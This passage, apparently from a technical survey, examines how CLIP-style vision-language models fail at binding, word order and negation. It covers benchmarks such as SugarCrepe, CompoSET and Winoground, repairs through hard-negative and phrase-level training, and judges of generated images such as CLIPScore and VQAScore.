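Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, in three stages. They first gave ChatGPT true captions and a few worked examples, and asked it to change one element of each caption while keeping the sentence fluent and logical. People then compared the new captions with the images and removed any that were also true. For example, "a man and a girl" may still fit a picture captioned "a man and a child".

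The third stage removed the remaining text-only clues. For each pair, Hsieh and colleagues computed how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the true caption was than the false one. They placed the pairs on a grid with these two differences as its axes. Each cell has an opposite, where the false caption has the same advantages that the true caption has in the first. They randomly discarded pairs from the fuller cell until both held the same number. Afterwards, the false caption was more plausible as often as the true one was, and both text-only models fell to about 50% accuracy.

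The final set has 7,512 examples. Some replace an element of the caption, as when two bears playing in the water become a flock of ducks. Others swap two elements in the caption, so that "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" becomes a group swinging the racket while a man watches. The rest add something not in the picture, such as a trash can beside a fire hydrant. The table compares an early CLIP model with a later one that has about 17 times as many parameters and trained on five times as many images.

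| Change to the caption | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Property replaced | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Object added | 77.2% | 92.2% | 99% |
| Property added | 68.8% | 84.5% | 99% |
| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 62.2% | 99% |
| Properties swapped | 64.0% | 74.9% | 100% |

Of the 17 CLIP models, 15 scored between 91% and 97% on replaced objects, while none scored above 68% on swapped objects. Replacing an object is a small change of topic, since the false caption mentions something that isn't in the picture, whereas a caption with two objects swapped still mentions the same things. Larger models did much better on added objects but hardly any better on swapped ones, although the test has only 246 swapped-object examples, too few to make differences of a few points meaningful.

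Replacing a relation, such as changing "sitting" to "standing", puts a new word in the caption, but the larger model rejected such changes only 75% of the time, no more often than it rejected swapped properties. CLIP seems to detect a wrong word most reliably when the word names a thing.

### Synthetic images with one edit

SugarCrepe has no images for its false captions, so it cannot test whether a model chooses the right image for a given caption. Winoground can test this, but its photographs came from separate searches and differ in background, lighting and layout as well as in the detail being tested. Image generators have since made it possible to control these other differences more closely.

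In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) generated images of two or three everyday objects with specified colours or positions, and automatically discarded those that did not match the specification. They then tested 20 CLIP and SigLIP models. With two objects, the models chose the true caption over one with the colours swapped 55% to 76% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With three objects there are five wrong ways to assign the colours, so guessing gives 16.7%, and the models scored between 14% and 20%, about what guessing would give.

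With two objects, the models wrongly chose captions that repeated a colour or an object more often than captions that were true swaps. One such repetition is "a red cube and a red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. A judge with a complete list of the objects and colours in the picture would reject that caption because it leaves out blue, so these models are imperfect even at tracking which objects and colours are present. Placing the objects in a realistic scene instead of on a white background made the models better at choosing positions but worse at choosing colours, perhaps because the scene adds other colours.

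A text-only language model scored 51% on the two-object swaps, so the wording alone did not reveal the answer. Three generative models that were given the images scored 88% to 90% on the same colour swaps, and 82% to 90% with three objects, where the dual encoders scored at about chance. Gemma 3 had an unfair advantage because Sbrolli and colleagues had also used it to check the colours in the images, but Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 did about as well without that advantage.

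*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, October 2026) uses Winoground's arrangement of two images and two captions, but both images show the same scene with one edit. A language model described 80 busy scenes, such as a display cart in a sculpture garden, and proposed edits to them. An image generator drew each scene and then redrew it with one edit, such as turning a red tin blue. One author reviewed every result and discarded 22% of the edited images, which left 1,776 pairs. On average, 8% of the pixels differ between the two images of a pair, compared with about 97% in Winoground and several similar benchmarks.

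All 22 dual encoders in the study had group scores below 16.7%, the level expected from random scores. The best was a version of SigLIP 2, at 13.9%. The same model scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier benchmark with two captions and two images per example, where the two images show different scenes. Delisle and Perona conclude that the good results on earlier benchmarks came partly from differences between the images that were unrelated to the caption's meaning.

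The table gives group scores for three of the encoders. DreamLIP is a model trained on long, detailed captions and on shorter pieces of them.

| Edit | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best SigLIP 2 | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of one object changed | 20.4% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| Action changed | 7.9% | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| Number of objects changed | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| Object removed | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
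| One object moved | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Colours of two objects swapped | 2.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| Positions of two objects swapped | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| All edits | 4.4% | 13.9% | 13.7% |

Across all 22 encoders, group scores for a changed colour ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%. For swapped colours, every encoder except DreamLIP scored 5.8% or less. Both tests use the same scenes and the same property, but only a changed colour gives the new caption a colour that the old one did not name.

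Edits that remove an object are the closest case to an instruction such as "without numbers". The caption for the edited image uses the word "no", as in "but no glass bottle of water", and the encoders almost never matched both captions to the correct images. Most encoders also scored two or three points lower when the same edit appeared in a 25-word description instead of a four-word phrase, which suggests they may do worse on instructions that contain one constraint among many.

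Delisle and Perona also tested three generative models on 200 of the pairs, asking each to choose between two captions for an image or two images for a caption. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. A model that answered the four questions about a pair at random would get all four right one time in 16, so Haiku and Gemini did better than guessing, even though their scores are below 16.7%. Delisle and Perona asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, because the order of the options had a large effect. Gemini picked the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second. Sonnet may have had some advantage because it wrote the scene descriptions and captions.

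### What a score below chance means

A group score of 2%, where random scores give 16.7%, suggests that a model has learned something backwards but cannot establish it alone. Delisle and Perona interpret the results for swapped colours this way, writing that the encoders "systematically prefer the wrong assignment". Lo's theorem allows for this, since reversed pairings barely increase a model's training loss.

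Consider a judge that gives every caption one number and every image another, and adds them:

$$s(c,i) = f(c) + g(i).$$

A scorer of the form $f(c)+g(i)$ cannot pass the text test, because it would need $f(c_0) > f(c_1)$ for the first image and $f(c_1) > f(c_0)$ for the second. It fails the image test for the same reason, so its group score is always zero. However, it does not prefer the wrong pairing, because both pairings have the same total, $f(c_0)+f(c_1)+g(i_0)+g(i_1)$.

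On What's Up, an older benchmark of spatial relations that Delisle and Perona analyse in an appendix, CLIP nearly always picks the caption with "left of", whatever the image shows. It chooses the true caption over its opposite 90.7% of the time when the true caption contains "left of", and 11.2% of the time when it contains "right of". The average is 51%, about what guessing would give, but the group score is 0%.

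Any four scores can be split into a preference for one caption, $a$, a preference for one image, $b$, and a preference for the right pairing, $m$, around their average $\mu$:

$$\begin{aligned}
s(c_0,i_0) &= \mu + a + b + m, & s(c_1,i_0) &= \mu - a + b - m,\\
s(c_0,i_1) &= \mu + a - b - m, & s(c_1,i_1) &= \mu - a - b + m.
\end{aligned}$$

The model passes the text test when $m > |a|$, the image test when $m > |b|$, and the group test when $m$ exceeds both. If the three preferences are random and equally strong on average, $m$ is the largest in magnitude a third of the time and positive in half of those cases, which gives the figure of one in six. A model that systematically preferred wrong pairings would have a negative $m$ in most examples, but a model with a strong preference for one caption can fail just as often while its $m$ is zero or positive.

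In a dual encoder, similar images make this more likely. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the caption vectors and $v_0$ and $v_1$ the image vectors, all of length one, then

$$4m = (u_0-u_1)\cdot(v_0-v_1), \qquad 4a = (u_0-u_1)\cdot(v_0+v_1).$$

The average cosine between CLIP's vectors for an original CompoSET image and its edited version is 0.986, so $v_0-v_1$ has a length of 0.17 and $v_0+v_1$ has a length of 1.99, about 12 times as long. Changing the caption therefore tends to raise or lower both images' scores together. If the difference between the caption vectors pointed in a random direction, $m$ would exceed $|a|$ only about 3% of the time ($\arctan(1/12)/\pi$).

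By this estimate, a dual encoder with no information about the edit would have a group score below 3% on CompoSET, so 16.7% is the wrong baseline for it. CLIP's 2.2% on swapped colours is about what to expect from a model that doesn't encode which object has which colour, and is not evidence that CLIP has the colours reversed. The estimate also implies that the best encoder's 13.9% overall reflects some sensitivity to the edits. It is a rough estimate, because differences between captions don't point in random directions and other encoders may place the images further apart.

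The same arithmetic may explain why results differ between the benchmarks. Similar images make the text test harder, and similar captions make the image test harder. The two captions in each Winoground example use the same words, but most of the paired photographs differ widely, and CLIP's text score was about three times its image score. On CompoSET, where the images are nearly identical, all 22 encoders did better on the image test than on the text test. On the few Winoground examples whose photographs come from the same series and look alike, CLIP's text score fell to 8.7% and its group score was zero. Thrush and colleagues attributed such zeros to models always choosing the same image or the same caption.

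Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, object to the group score on these grounds. They argue that it understates what models know, and propose counting an example as correct if the right pairing has the higher total:

$$s(c_0,i_0)+s(c_1,i_1) > s(c_0,i_1)+s(c_1,i_0).$$

This is the same as testing whether $m$ is positive. Random guessing now scores 50%. The table shows the effect on Winoground and on ColorSwap, a benchmark in which the two captions swap colours.

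| Model | Winoground, group | Winoground, matching | ColorSwap, group | ColorSwap, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 7.3% | 60.0% | 12.0% | 77.7% |
| SigLIP B/16 | 10.3% | 67.0% | 30.3% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 97.4% |

CLIP's matching scores are above 50% on both benchmarks, and far above it for swapped colours. If CLIP preferred wrong pairings, the scores would be below 50%. ColorSwap's images are not edits of a single scene, so these results do not settle whether CLIP prefers wrong pairings in CompoSET, but scoring CompoSET's swaps in the same way would.

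Most of the jump from 7.3% to 60.0% comes from matching being an easier test. CLIP's matching score on Winoground is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.4% as the first result above human performance, but the human figure of 85.5% is a group score, and people would presumably score higher on matching too.

Judges still differ widely on the stricter group score. GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) scored 69.8% on Winoground without matching. Being generative is not enough for a high score, though. SmolVLM, a small generative model with 256 million parameters, had the same group score as CLIP ViT-B/16 and a matching score only about two points higher.

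Zhu and colleagues also show how to convert a model's matching score into a group score. The model chooses the pairing with the higher total in each example, then trains on its own choices until the chosen pairs outscore the others. A longer version starts with the examples where the totals differ most and gradually adds the rest. It raised SigLIP's result on Winoground from 67.0% to 72.5%. Both methods require the data to be grouped in advance into sets of two images and two captions. When they pooled all of Winoground's images and captions and used SigLIP to find the best one-to-one assignment, its accuracy was 44.4%.

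A judge of instructions rarely has this kind of help. It usually scores one response to one instruction and accepts the response if the score is above a threshold. The group test is closer to that decision than matching is, because a model passes it exactly when a single threshold can separate the two right pairs from the two wrong ones. If the judge instead ranks several responses to the same instruction, its preference between instructions cancels out, but its preference between responses remains and can outweigh a small $m$. Zhu and colleagues are right that CLIP's vectors contain more information about binding than its group scores suggest, but a developer who relies on a threshold can't use most of that information.

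## Repairing CLIP with hard negatives

Random batches seldom contain near misses, so the obvious repair is to add some. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by training CLIP further on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with near misses added to each batch. They kept CLIP's architecture.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made false captions with a grammar parser, which finds two elements of the same kind in a caption and swaps them. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" can become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". The elements can be nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or longer noun phrases, so a caption has up to five false versions, and each pass through the data uses one of them. For each photograph, they also used the original CLIP to find the three most similar photographs, and added one of the three to the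 batch along with its own true and false captions.

Ordinary CLIP training compares $N$ images with $N$ captions, which gives an $N \times N$ table of scores. Adding one false caption for every true one makes the table $N \times 2N$. For each image, the model must pick the true caption out of $2N$. It picks an image only for the $N$ true captions, because the false ones have no matching image.

As a control, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP on the same photographs without the added negatives. The first four rows of the table are parts of their ARO benchmark, and the last is a standard object recognition test.

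| | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Properties | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| ImageNet | 75% | 74% | 72% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a gain on relations from 63% for the control to 81%. Ordinary fine-tuning made CLIP worse at recognising normal word order, which is consistent with random negatives doing little to teach it. Because the researchers did not test the false captions and the similar photographs separately, the results don't show how much each contributed.

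### Testing the repair on SugarCrepe

ARO's false captions use much the same swaps as NegCLIP's training data, so a model could do well on ARO by learning how such captions read. Hsieh and colleagues checked this when they built SugarCrepe, whose false captions are as fluent and plausible as the true ones. They fine-tuned CLIP on one type of false caption at a time, then tested it on SugarCrepe and on a reproduction of the older, rule-based tests, using COCO photographs for both.

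| Training | Old swaps | SugarCrepe swaps | Old replacements | SugarCrepe replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 71.6% | 63.3% | 75.7% | 80.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 84.8% |
| Swap negatives | 94.5% | 76.2% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Replacement negatives | 90.0% | 74.9% | 94.5% | 88.3% |
| Negation negatives | 68.9% | 70.3% | 77.2% | 85.0% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 95.3% | 98.7% |

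Training with swap negatives raised accuracy on the old swaps 26 points above ordinary fine-tuning, but only five points above it on SugarCrepe's swaps, or about 49 of 912 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a larger gain on SugarCrepe's swaps, nearly eight points over the original model.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models learned to exploit clues in the false captions. The two tests also contain different swaps, so the gap between 26 and five points doesn't measure exactly how much the clues helped. Some of the learning still seems real, since training on replacements also improved accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps.

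The negation negatives are the clearest example of a shortcut. They are true captions with a word such as "no" or "not" inserted. A model trained on them scored 99.5% on the old negation test, compared with 61.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, but gained almost nothing on any other test. It could get that score by rejecting every caption that contains a negative word, including true ones such as "a street with no cars".

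### Hard positives

NegCLIP's training has a similar gap, because every altered caption in the batch is false and the model is never trained on an alteration that leaves a caption true. Testing it on hard positives, which are harmless rewordings, can show whether it has learned to penalise alterations in general. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) introduced hard positives into tests of image-caption models in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. They found that the behaviour of models trained on hard negatives casts doubt on whether those models understand what captions mean.

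SugarCrepe++, by Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), gives each image two true captions with different wording and one false caption. A model passes only if it scores both true captions above the false one. A model that scored at random would pass a third of the time, because each of the three captions is equally likely to rank last.

Delisle and Perona ran both benchmarks on CLoVe, another version of CLIP fine-tuned on false captions. CLoVe scored 84.9% on SugarCrepe, above the 78.6% of CLIP ViT-B/32, the small model that NegCLIP also started from. On SugarCrepe++ it scored 56.1%, below the small model's 65.5%. A developer who looked only at SugarCrepe would have chosen the model that handles rewording worse. SugarCrepe++ also leaves out the captions that add something to the scene, so the two benchmarks differ in more than rewording. NegCLIP improved on both, from 78.6% to 83.4% on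 SugarCrepe and from 65.5% to 67.4% on SugarCrepe++, so training on hard negatives does not always make a model handle rewording worse.

Pham and colleagues measured swaps alone and found a larger effect. CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM are two more models trained with negatives made by rules. The last column is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, where the model, without further training, names the object in a picture by comparing the picture with a list of class names.

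| Model | SugarCrepe swaps | SugarCrepe++ swaps | ImageNet, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.7% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| CE-CLIP | 74.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6% | 32.2% | 51.1% |

NegCLIP, CE-CLIP and DAC-LLM score within a point of each other on SugarCrepe, but on SugarCrepe++ CE-CLIP scores only one point above the 33.3% expected from random scores, and DAC-LLM scores slightly below it. A judge like CE-CLIP would often score a violating response above a compliant one that was worded unexpectedly.

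NegCLIP also loses more accuracy on ImageNet here, nearly eight points instead of three. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report 75% for the original CLIP, which is too high for a zero-shot score, so they probably trained a classifier on the model's image features. Zero-shot accuracy is more relevant to a judge, which relies directly on the score between an image and a text.

### Transfer to edited images

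NegCLIP had a group score of 7.0% on CompoSET, whose paired images differ by one edit. Delisle and Perona compare this with 7.8% for a CLIP model that was trained on two billion images and divides each picture into finer patches. They conclude that hard-negative captions do not help with edited images.

The model that NegCLIP started from scored only 4.4%. NegCLIP also beat that model on eight of the nine other benchmarks in the study, including ColorSwap, where its group score rose from 8.7% to 14.0%. However, the comparison does not control for ordinary fine-tuning on COCO, which helped considerably on SugarCrepe. NegCLIP's training also used similar photographs as harder images, although Delisle and Perona describe it as altering only the text. CLoVe scored 5.5% on CompoSET. It beat the starting model on five of the ten benchmarks and did worse on the other five.

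### Choosing what to change

Pham and colleagues review several ways developers have tried to make better negatives. Swapping words by rule, or replacing them with a small language model such as BERT, takes the least computation, but a model can learn to recognise the resulting captions. Larger language models write more natural false captions, but they need more computation and make some errors. Developers can also give a false caption to an image generator to produce a matching image. The model can then compare each image with both captions and each caption with both images, but generating images for a whole training set takes a great deal of computation.

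All these methods leave open which word to change. Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026), in *Concrete Jungle*, propose choosing words that name something people can perceive. Changing "dog" to "horse" has an obvious effect on a picture, while changing "pleasant" to "dull" may have almost none. Their system, ConcretePlant, looks up a caption's words in a published list of concreteness ratings and picks one of the highest-rated. A language model replaces only that word, and an image generator redraws the picture to match.

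Im and colleagues trained CLIP on three sets of hard negatives that differed in how the changed word was chosen. Accuracy on SugarCrepe was 78.0% with less concrete words, 78.3% with random words and 81.7% with concrete ones. On SugarCrepe++, the score for choosing captions was 63.4% with random words and 65.1% with concrete ones.

The concrete negatives were the easiest of the three sets. Before this training, an existing model already chose the right caption for 92% of them, compared with 84% of the less concrete ones. A negative can apparently be so close to the true pair that the model learns little from it, because the image doesn't show what makes the caption wrong. Tonmoy's audio experiments also suggested that closeness alone is a poor guide to choosing negatives.

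The easy negatives in a batch cause a further problem. A single near miss gets more weight in training than any single random negative, but a batch of 1,024 pairs has about 2,000 random negatives, and their small weights add up. Im and colleagues measured the near miss's share of the total push away from wrong answers at under 20%. In a batch of 256 it was above 32%, but overall performance fell slightly. They therefore kept the large batch and added a margin $m$ to the near miss's score in the denominator of the loss:

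$$\exp(s_{\text{true}}) + \exp(s_{\text{near miss}} + m) + \sum \exp(s_{\text{random}}).$$

A margin of 2 multiplies the near miss's term by about 7.4. Im and colleagues vary the margin $m$ from −2 to 2, with larger values for more concrete words. This raised accuracy on SugarCrepe from 81.7% to 83.0%. Across the benchmarks, a fixed margin of 1 averaged 54.1%, compared with 54.2% for the varying margin, so the simpler fixed margin is probably enough.

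Using concrete words instead of random ones lowered the average score on a set of general image recognition and search tests from 42.2% to 41.0%. That was still higher than the original CLIP's 38.5%, partly because training on COCO improves image search.

### Training on shorter captions

Pham and colleagues don't use hard negatives. They see long captions as part of the problem, so they also train the model on short phrases taken from those captions. A phrase such as "a red couch" gives the model fewer clues for finding the matching picture, since another picture might well contain a couch and something red.

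Their model, C2LIP, starts from SigLIP, and its training adds two losses to the usual one. For the first, a parser extracts the noun phrases from every caption in the batch, and the model learns which phrases belong to which image:

$$L_{\text{phrase}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}(\alpha\, v_i\cdot c_j + b)\big).$$

Here $v_i$ is an image vector, $c_j$ is a phrase vector, $K$ is the number of phrases, and $\alpha$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the phrase comes from the image's own caption and −1 otherwise. The second loss uses each phrase to pick out the most relevant patches of the image, then compares it with those patches. It is meant to teach binding before the model merges all the patches into one vector. After training, the model works exactly like SigLIP and needs no more compute to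 run.

Pham and colleagues also trained SigLIP on the same data with only its usual loss.

| | Original SigLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | C2LIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe swaps | 65.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% |
| SugarCrepe++ swaps | 48.0% | 49.8% | 55.2% |
| SugarCrepe++ replacements | 73.8% | 73.5% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 76.1% | 75.9% | 73.5% |

C2LIP loses less than three points on ImageNet and improves on every other row of the table. Its lead over NegCLIP on SugarCrepe++ swaps comes mostly from its better starting point, since both models gain seven to eight points over the models they started from. C2LIP's real advantage is that it improves more broadly, while NegCLIP makes no progress on SugarCrepe++ replacements and loses much more on ImageNet.

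The gains were also uneven. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped properties was 4.6 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on its swapped objects was only two points higher, a difference of about five examples. A phrase like "a red couch" links a colour to an object but gives no information about who is doing what to whom.

DreamLIP uses a related method, in which a generative vision-language model writes a detailed new caption for each training image and the encoder learns to match the image with several short pieces of that caption. Delisle and Perona tested a version trained on 30 million images. It nearly matched the best encoder on CompoSET and had a group score of 61.0% on ColorSwap, where no other encoder in their main comparison exceeded 45%. Its CompoSET score also held up on longer captions, at 13.1% for the shortest and 13.7% for the longest. On SugarCrepe++, however,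 it was no better than several ordinary CLIP models.

The loss in zero-shot ability is harder to judge. Pham and colleagues measured 31.6% accuracy on ImageNet for a DreamLIP model trained from scratch on about three million images, compared with 68.4% for a CLIP model of the same design. CLIP was trained on more than a hundred times as many images, which probably explains most of the difference. Writing detailed captions for every image is also expensive.

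### The limits of a single vector

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that one vector cannot hold all the necessary information, which would limit what better training can achieve. They prove that no set of CLIP-like vectors compared by cosine can meet all their conditions for representing what is in an image, which properties belong to which objects (binding), where things are and what is absent. This need not contradict Lo's proof that vectors with enough dimensions can represent binding, because Kang and colleagues require the same space to represent all four, under particular assumptions about how it does so.

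The training objective could also cause the failures of existing models, so those failures don't settle the question. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*, prove that some text encoders reach the best possible value of an idealised version of CLIP's objective even though they cannot detect swaps, replacements or additions. Training on that objective therefore doesn't favour encoders that can detect them.

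Negation is a useful test case because a single vector could in principle handle it. If the vector for "no person" pointed exactly opposite to the vector for "a person", cosine similarity would rank all images in reverse order. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far CLIP is from this. For queries such as "a dog", CLIP ranks images with the object above images without it, with an AUROC of 0.88. For queries such as "no dog", its AUROC was 0.11, close to the 0.12 expected from a model that ignored the word "no", because the correct images are now the ones without the object.

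NegCLIP scored 0.09, and four models trained specifically on negated captions scored between 0.11 and 0.19. So if a model like these is used as a judge, forbidding something in the instruction can raise the score of outputs that contain it.

Alshehri and colleagues then looked for the missing information in the text vectors. They split the vector for a query, $t$, into a part built from the vectors for the objects it names and a remainder, and increased the weight $\lambda$ of the remainder:

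$$t_\lambda = t_{\text{objects}} + \lambda\, t_{\text{remainder}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the original query. For "no dog", the AUROC rose from 0.12 to about 0.66 as $\lambda$ grew, so CLIP's text encoder does encode the negation, but too weakly to outweigh the mention of a dog. For queries of the form "neither A nor B", the remainder itself pointed the wrong way, with an AUROC of 0.17, so amplifying it did not help. The claim that the encoder has the information and cosine similarity fails to use it therefore fits simple negation moderately well but does not fit "neither" at all.

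Alshehri and colleagues blame the cosine score for the failure of fine-tuning, but cosine would work if the text encoder produced a vector pointing the other way. Their results show that current training does not produce such a vector, but do not rule out that other training could.

Their remedy, called LCSE, is to apply the logic outside the model. A language model splits the query into objects and notes which ones must be absent. CLIP scores each object separately, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. For "an umbrella and no person", the method replaces the probability of a person, $p$, with $1-p$ and takes the harmonic mean of the two values, which is low if either is low. It then corrects CLIP's original score $s$:

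$$s' = s + \frac{1}{30}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{logic}}}{1-p_{\text{logic}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{mean}}}{1-p_{\text{mean}}}\right].$$

Here $p_{\text{logic}}$ is the harmonic mean and $p_{\text{mean}}$ is the plain average of the original probabilities. Suppose two photographs both have a 0.9 probability of showing an umbrella, but the probability of a person is 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The first photograph's score falls by 0.08 and the second's rises by 0.07. These corrections are large, because a cosine difference of 0.15 separates a probability of 0.1 from one of 0.9.

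This raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3% to 85.5% on a new benchmark of such queries, where guessing gives 50%. The best fine-tuned model scored 73.2%. The method left CLIP's performance on ordinary image search almost unchanged. Alshehri and colleagues designed the benchmark around the kind of logic their method performs, but the method also raised CLIP's accuracy on an existing multiple-choice test of negation from 39.3% to 60.3%.

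Kang and colleagues propose dropping the single vector instead. They compare every word of the caption with every patch of the image and train a small network to turn the resulting grid into a score. In Alshehri and colleagues' tests, this method scored only 53.6% on the new benchmark, and it found the right photograph among the top five results 34.6% of the time, compared with 55.3% for CLIP. These results are evidence against one trained network, but they don't refute the impossibility proof.

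LCSE does not solve binding, which Alshehri and colleagues leave for future work. Splitting "a red cube and a blue sphere" into two queries helps only if CLIP can tell a red cube from a blue cube beside something red. The evidence that a single vector loses information is somewhat stronger for binding. Pham and colleagues connected SigLIP's image encoder, unchanged, to a language model that receives the image's patches separately. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose from 65.8% to 77.0%. This suggests that the encoder had more information about binding than SigLIP's own score used, but the language model also replaced SigLIP's text encoder and may simply have processed the captions better. In C2LIP, the loss designed to teach binding before the patches merge added only 0.3 points to the SugarCrepe average, while the simpler loss on noun phrases added 3.6.

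## Scoring generated images and robot recordings against a command

For an image generator the caption comes first, as an order, and a judge then has to decide whether the picture shows what the user asked for. The most common automatic judge has been CLIPScore, the rescaled version of CLIP's cosine that Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021. For a prompt vector $u$ and an image vector $v$, it is

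$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5\,\max(\cos(u,v),\,0).$$

To compare two generators, developers give both the same prompts and compare their average CLIPScores. They also use CLIPScore to choose the best of several images made from one prompt. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that developers of most text-to-image systems of the time reported CLIPScore, despite CLIP's known trouble with swapped words.

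### Asking for a yes or a no

Lin and colleagues proposed replacing the cosine with a question. Their VQAScore puts the prompt into a template, such as "Does this figure show 'a red cube on a blue sphere'? Please answer yes or no", and gives it to a vision-language model along with the image. The score is the probability that the model answers "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t) = P(\text{Yes} \mid i,\, q(t)),$$

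where $i$ is the image, $t$ the prompt and $q(t)$ the question. Two images that would both get a "yes" can therefore still have different scores, such as 0.95 and 0.6.

This method works with any vision-language model that exposes its probabilities. Lin and colleagues got their best results from CLIP-FlanT5. They built it by connecting a CLIP image encoder to FlanT5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, and trained the combination on 665,000 examples of visual question answering. CLIP-FlanT5 processes the image and the question together, as a cross-encoder does.

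The table compares VQAScore with CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2. The last two are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's preferences between generated images. In DrawBench, people label each image as matching its prompt or not. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) has 1,600 prompts from professional designers, such as one for three flowers, one red, one yellow and one blue. People rated the results from ten image and video generators from 1 to 5, and the last column gives each score's correlation with their ratings of images.

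| Scorer | Winoground, group score | DrawBench, AUROC | GenAI-Bench, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7% | 0.50 | 0 |
| CLIPScore | 7.8% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| HPSv2 | 4.0% | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| PickScore | 6.8% | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5) | 46.0% | 0.85 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore was no better than guessing at separating matching images from mismatched ones on DrawBench, but on Pick-a-Pic it agreed with people's choice between two images 76% of the time, compared with 84% for VQAScore. VQAScore's lead was larger on complicated prompts. On the Winoground examples that need counting, comparison or logic, VQAScore's group score was 51.1% and CLIPScore's was 4.4%.

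*GenAI-Bench* also tested the scores as a way of choosing images. Picking the image with the highest VQAScore from three to nine candidates raised the average human rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points for the generators DALL-E 3 and SD-XL. Picking by CLIPScore often left the rating unchanged or lowered it. All the candidates shared a prompt, so this failure cannot come from CLIP scoring some prompts higher than others.

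Most newer scorers for images and robots, including VQAScore, are not contrastive dual encoders. Their training still depends on which answers count as wrong. Comparing them with CLIPScore mixes the effects of architecture and data, because VQAScore adds a large language model, processes image and text jointly, and trains on several hundred thousand question-answer pairs. The choice of language model also matters. When Lin and colleagues kept the training recipe but replaced FlanT5 with a model based on Llama 2, the Winoground group score fell from 46.0% to 29.8%.

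PickScore comes closer to isolating the effect of the training data, since it is still a dual encoder. After training on preferences, it agreed much more closely with human ratings but did no better on Winoground, although it also started from a larger CLIP model. Preferences are probably the wrong data for teaching a judge to detect violations. According to *GenAI-Bench*, the prompts in such collections are fairly simple and the ratings mainly reflect image quality, so few of the rejected images are likely to be near misses.

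In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap between dual encoders and question-based scorers. They compared twelve automatic measures with human ratings, separately for colours, counts, spatial relations and other categories. CLIPScore was never among the best measures, but HPS, another CLIP model tuned on preferences, often was. Its correlations with the human ratings were comparable to those of question-based scorers. A dual encoder can thus agree well with people about typical generated images and still fail when two captions differ only in who does what.

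### Splitting a prompt into several questions

A prompt with five requirements seems to need five checks. TIFA, a method from 2023, uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with expected answers. For "parent pointing at child", one question is who is pointing at the child. A vision-language model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones. Davidsonian Scene Graph, a later method, uses only yes-or-no questions, and the expected answer is always "yes".

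The questions can omit which description in the prompt belongs to which person or object. Given a prompt about someone talking happily on the phone while another person sits angrily, Davidsonian Scene Graph asked whether the someone is happy and whether there is another person. Swapping the two moods changes neither answer. When Lin and colleagues ran every method with the same CLIP-FlanT5 model, the Winoground group score was 9.8% for Davidsonian Scene Graph and 16.0% for TIFA, compared with 46.0% for the single question. Another model, LLaVA-1.5, was also unreliable, answering "yes" to 80% of the Davidsonian questions whose correct answer was "no".

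Counting correct answers also produces many ties, which count as failures on Winoground. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with Qwen3.5-27B, a recent open model. On identical questions, averaging the probabilities of "yes" instead of counting answers raised the group score from 48.5% to 64.8%. VQAScore reached 75.5% with the same model, so splitting the prompt still lowered the score.

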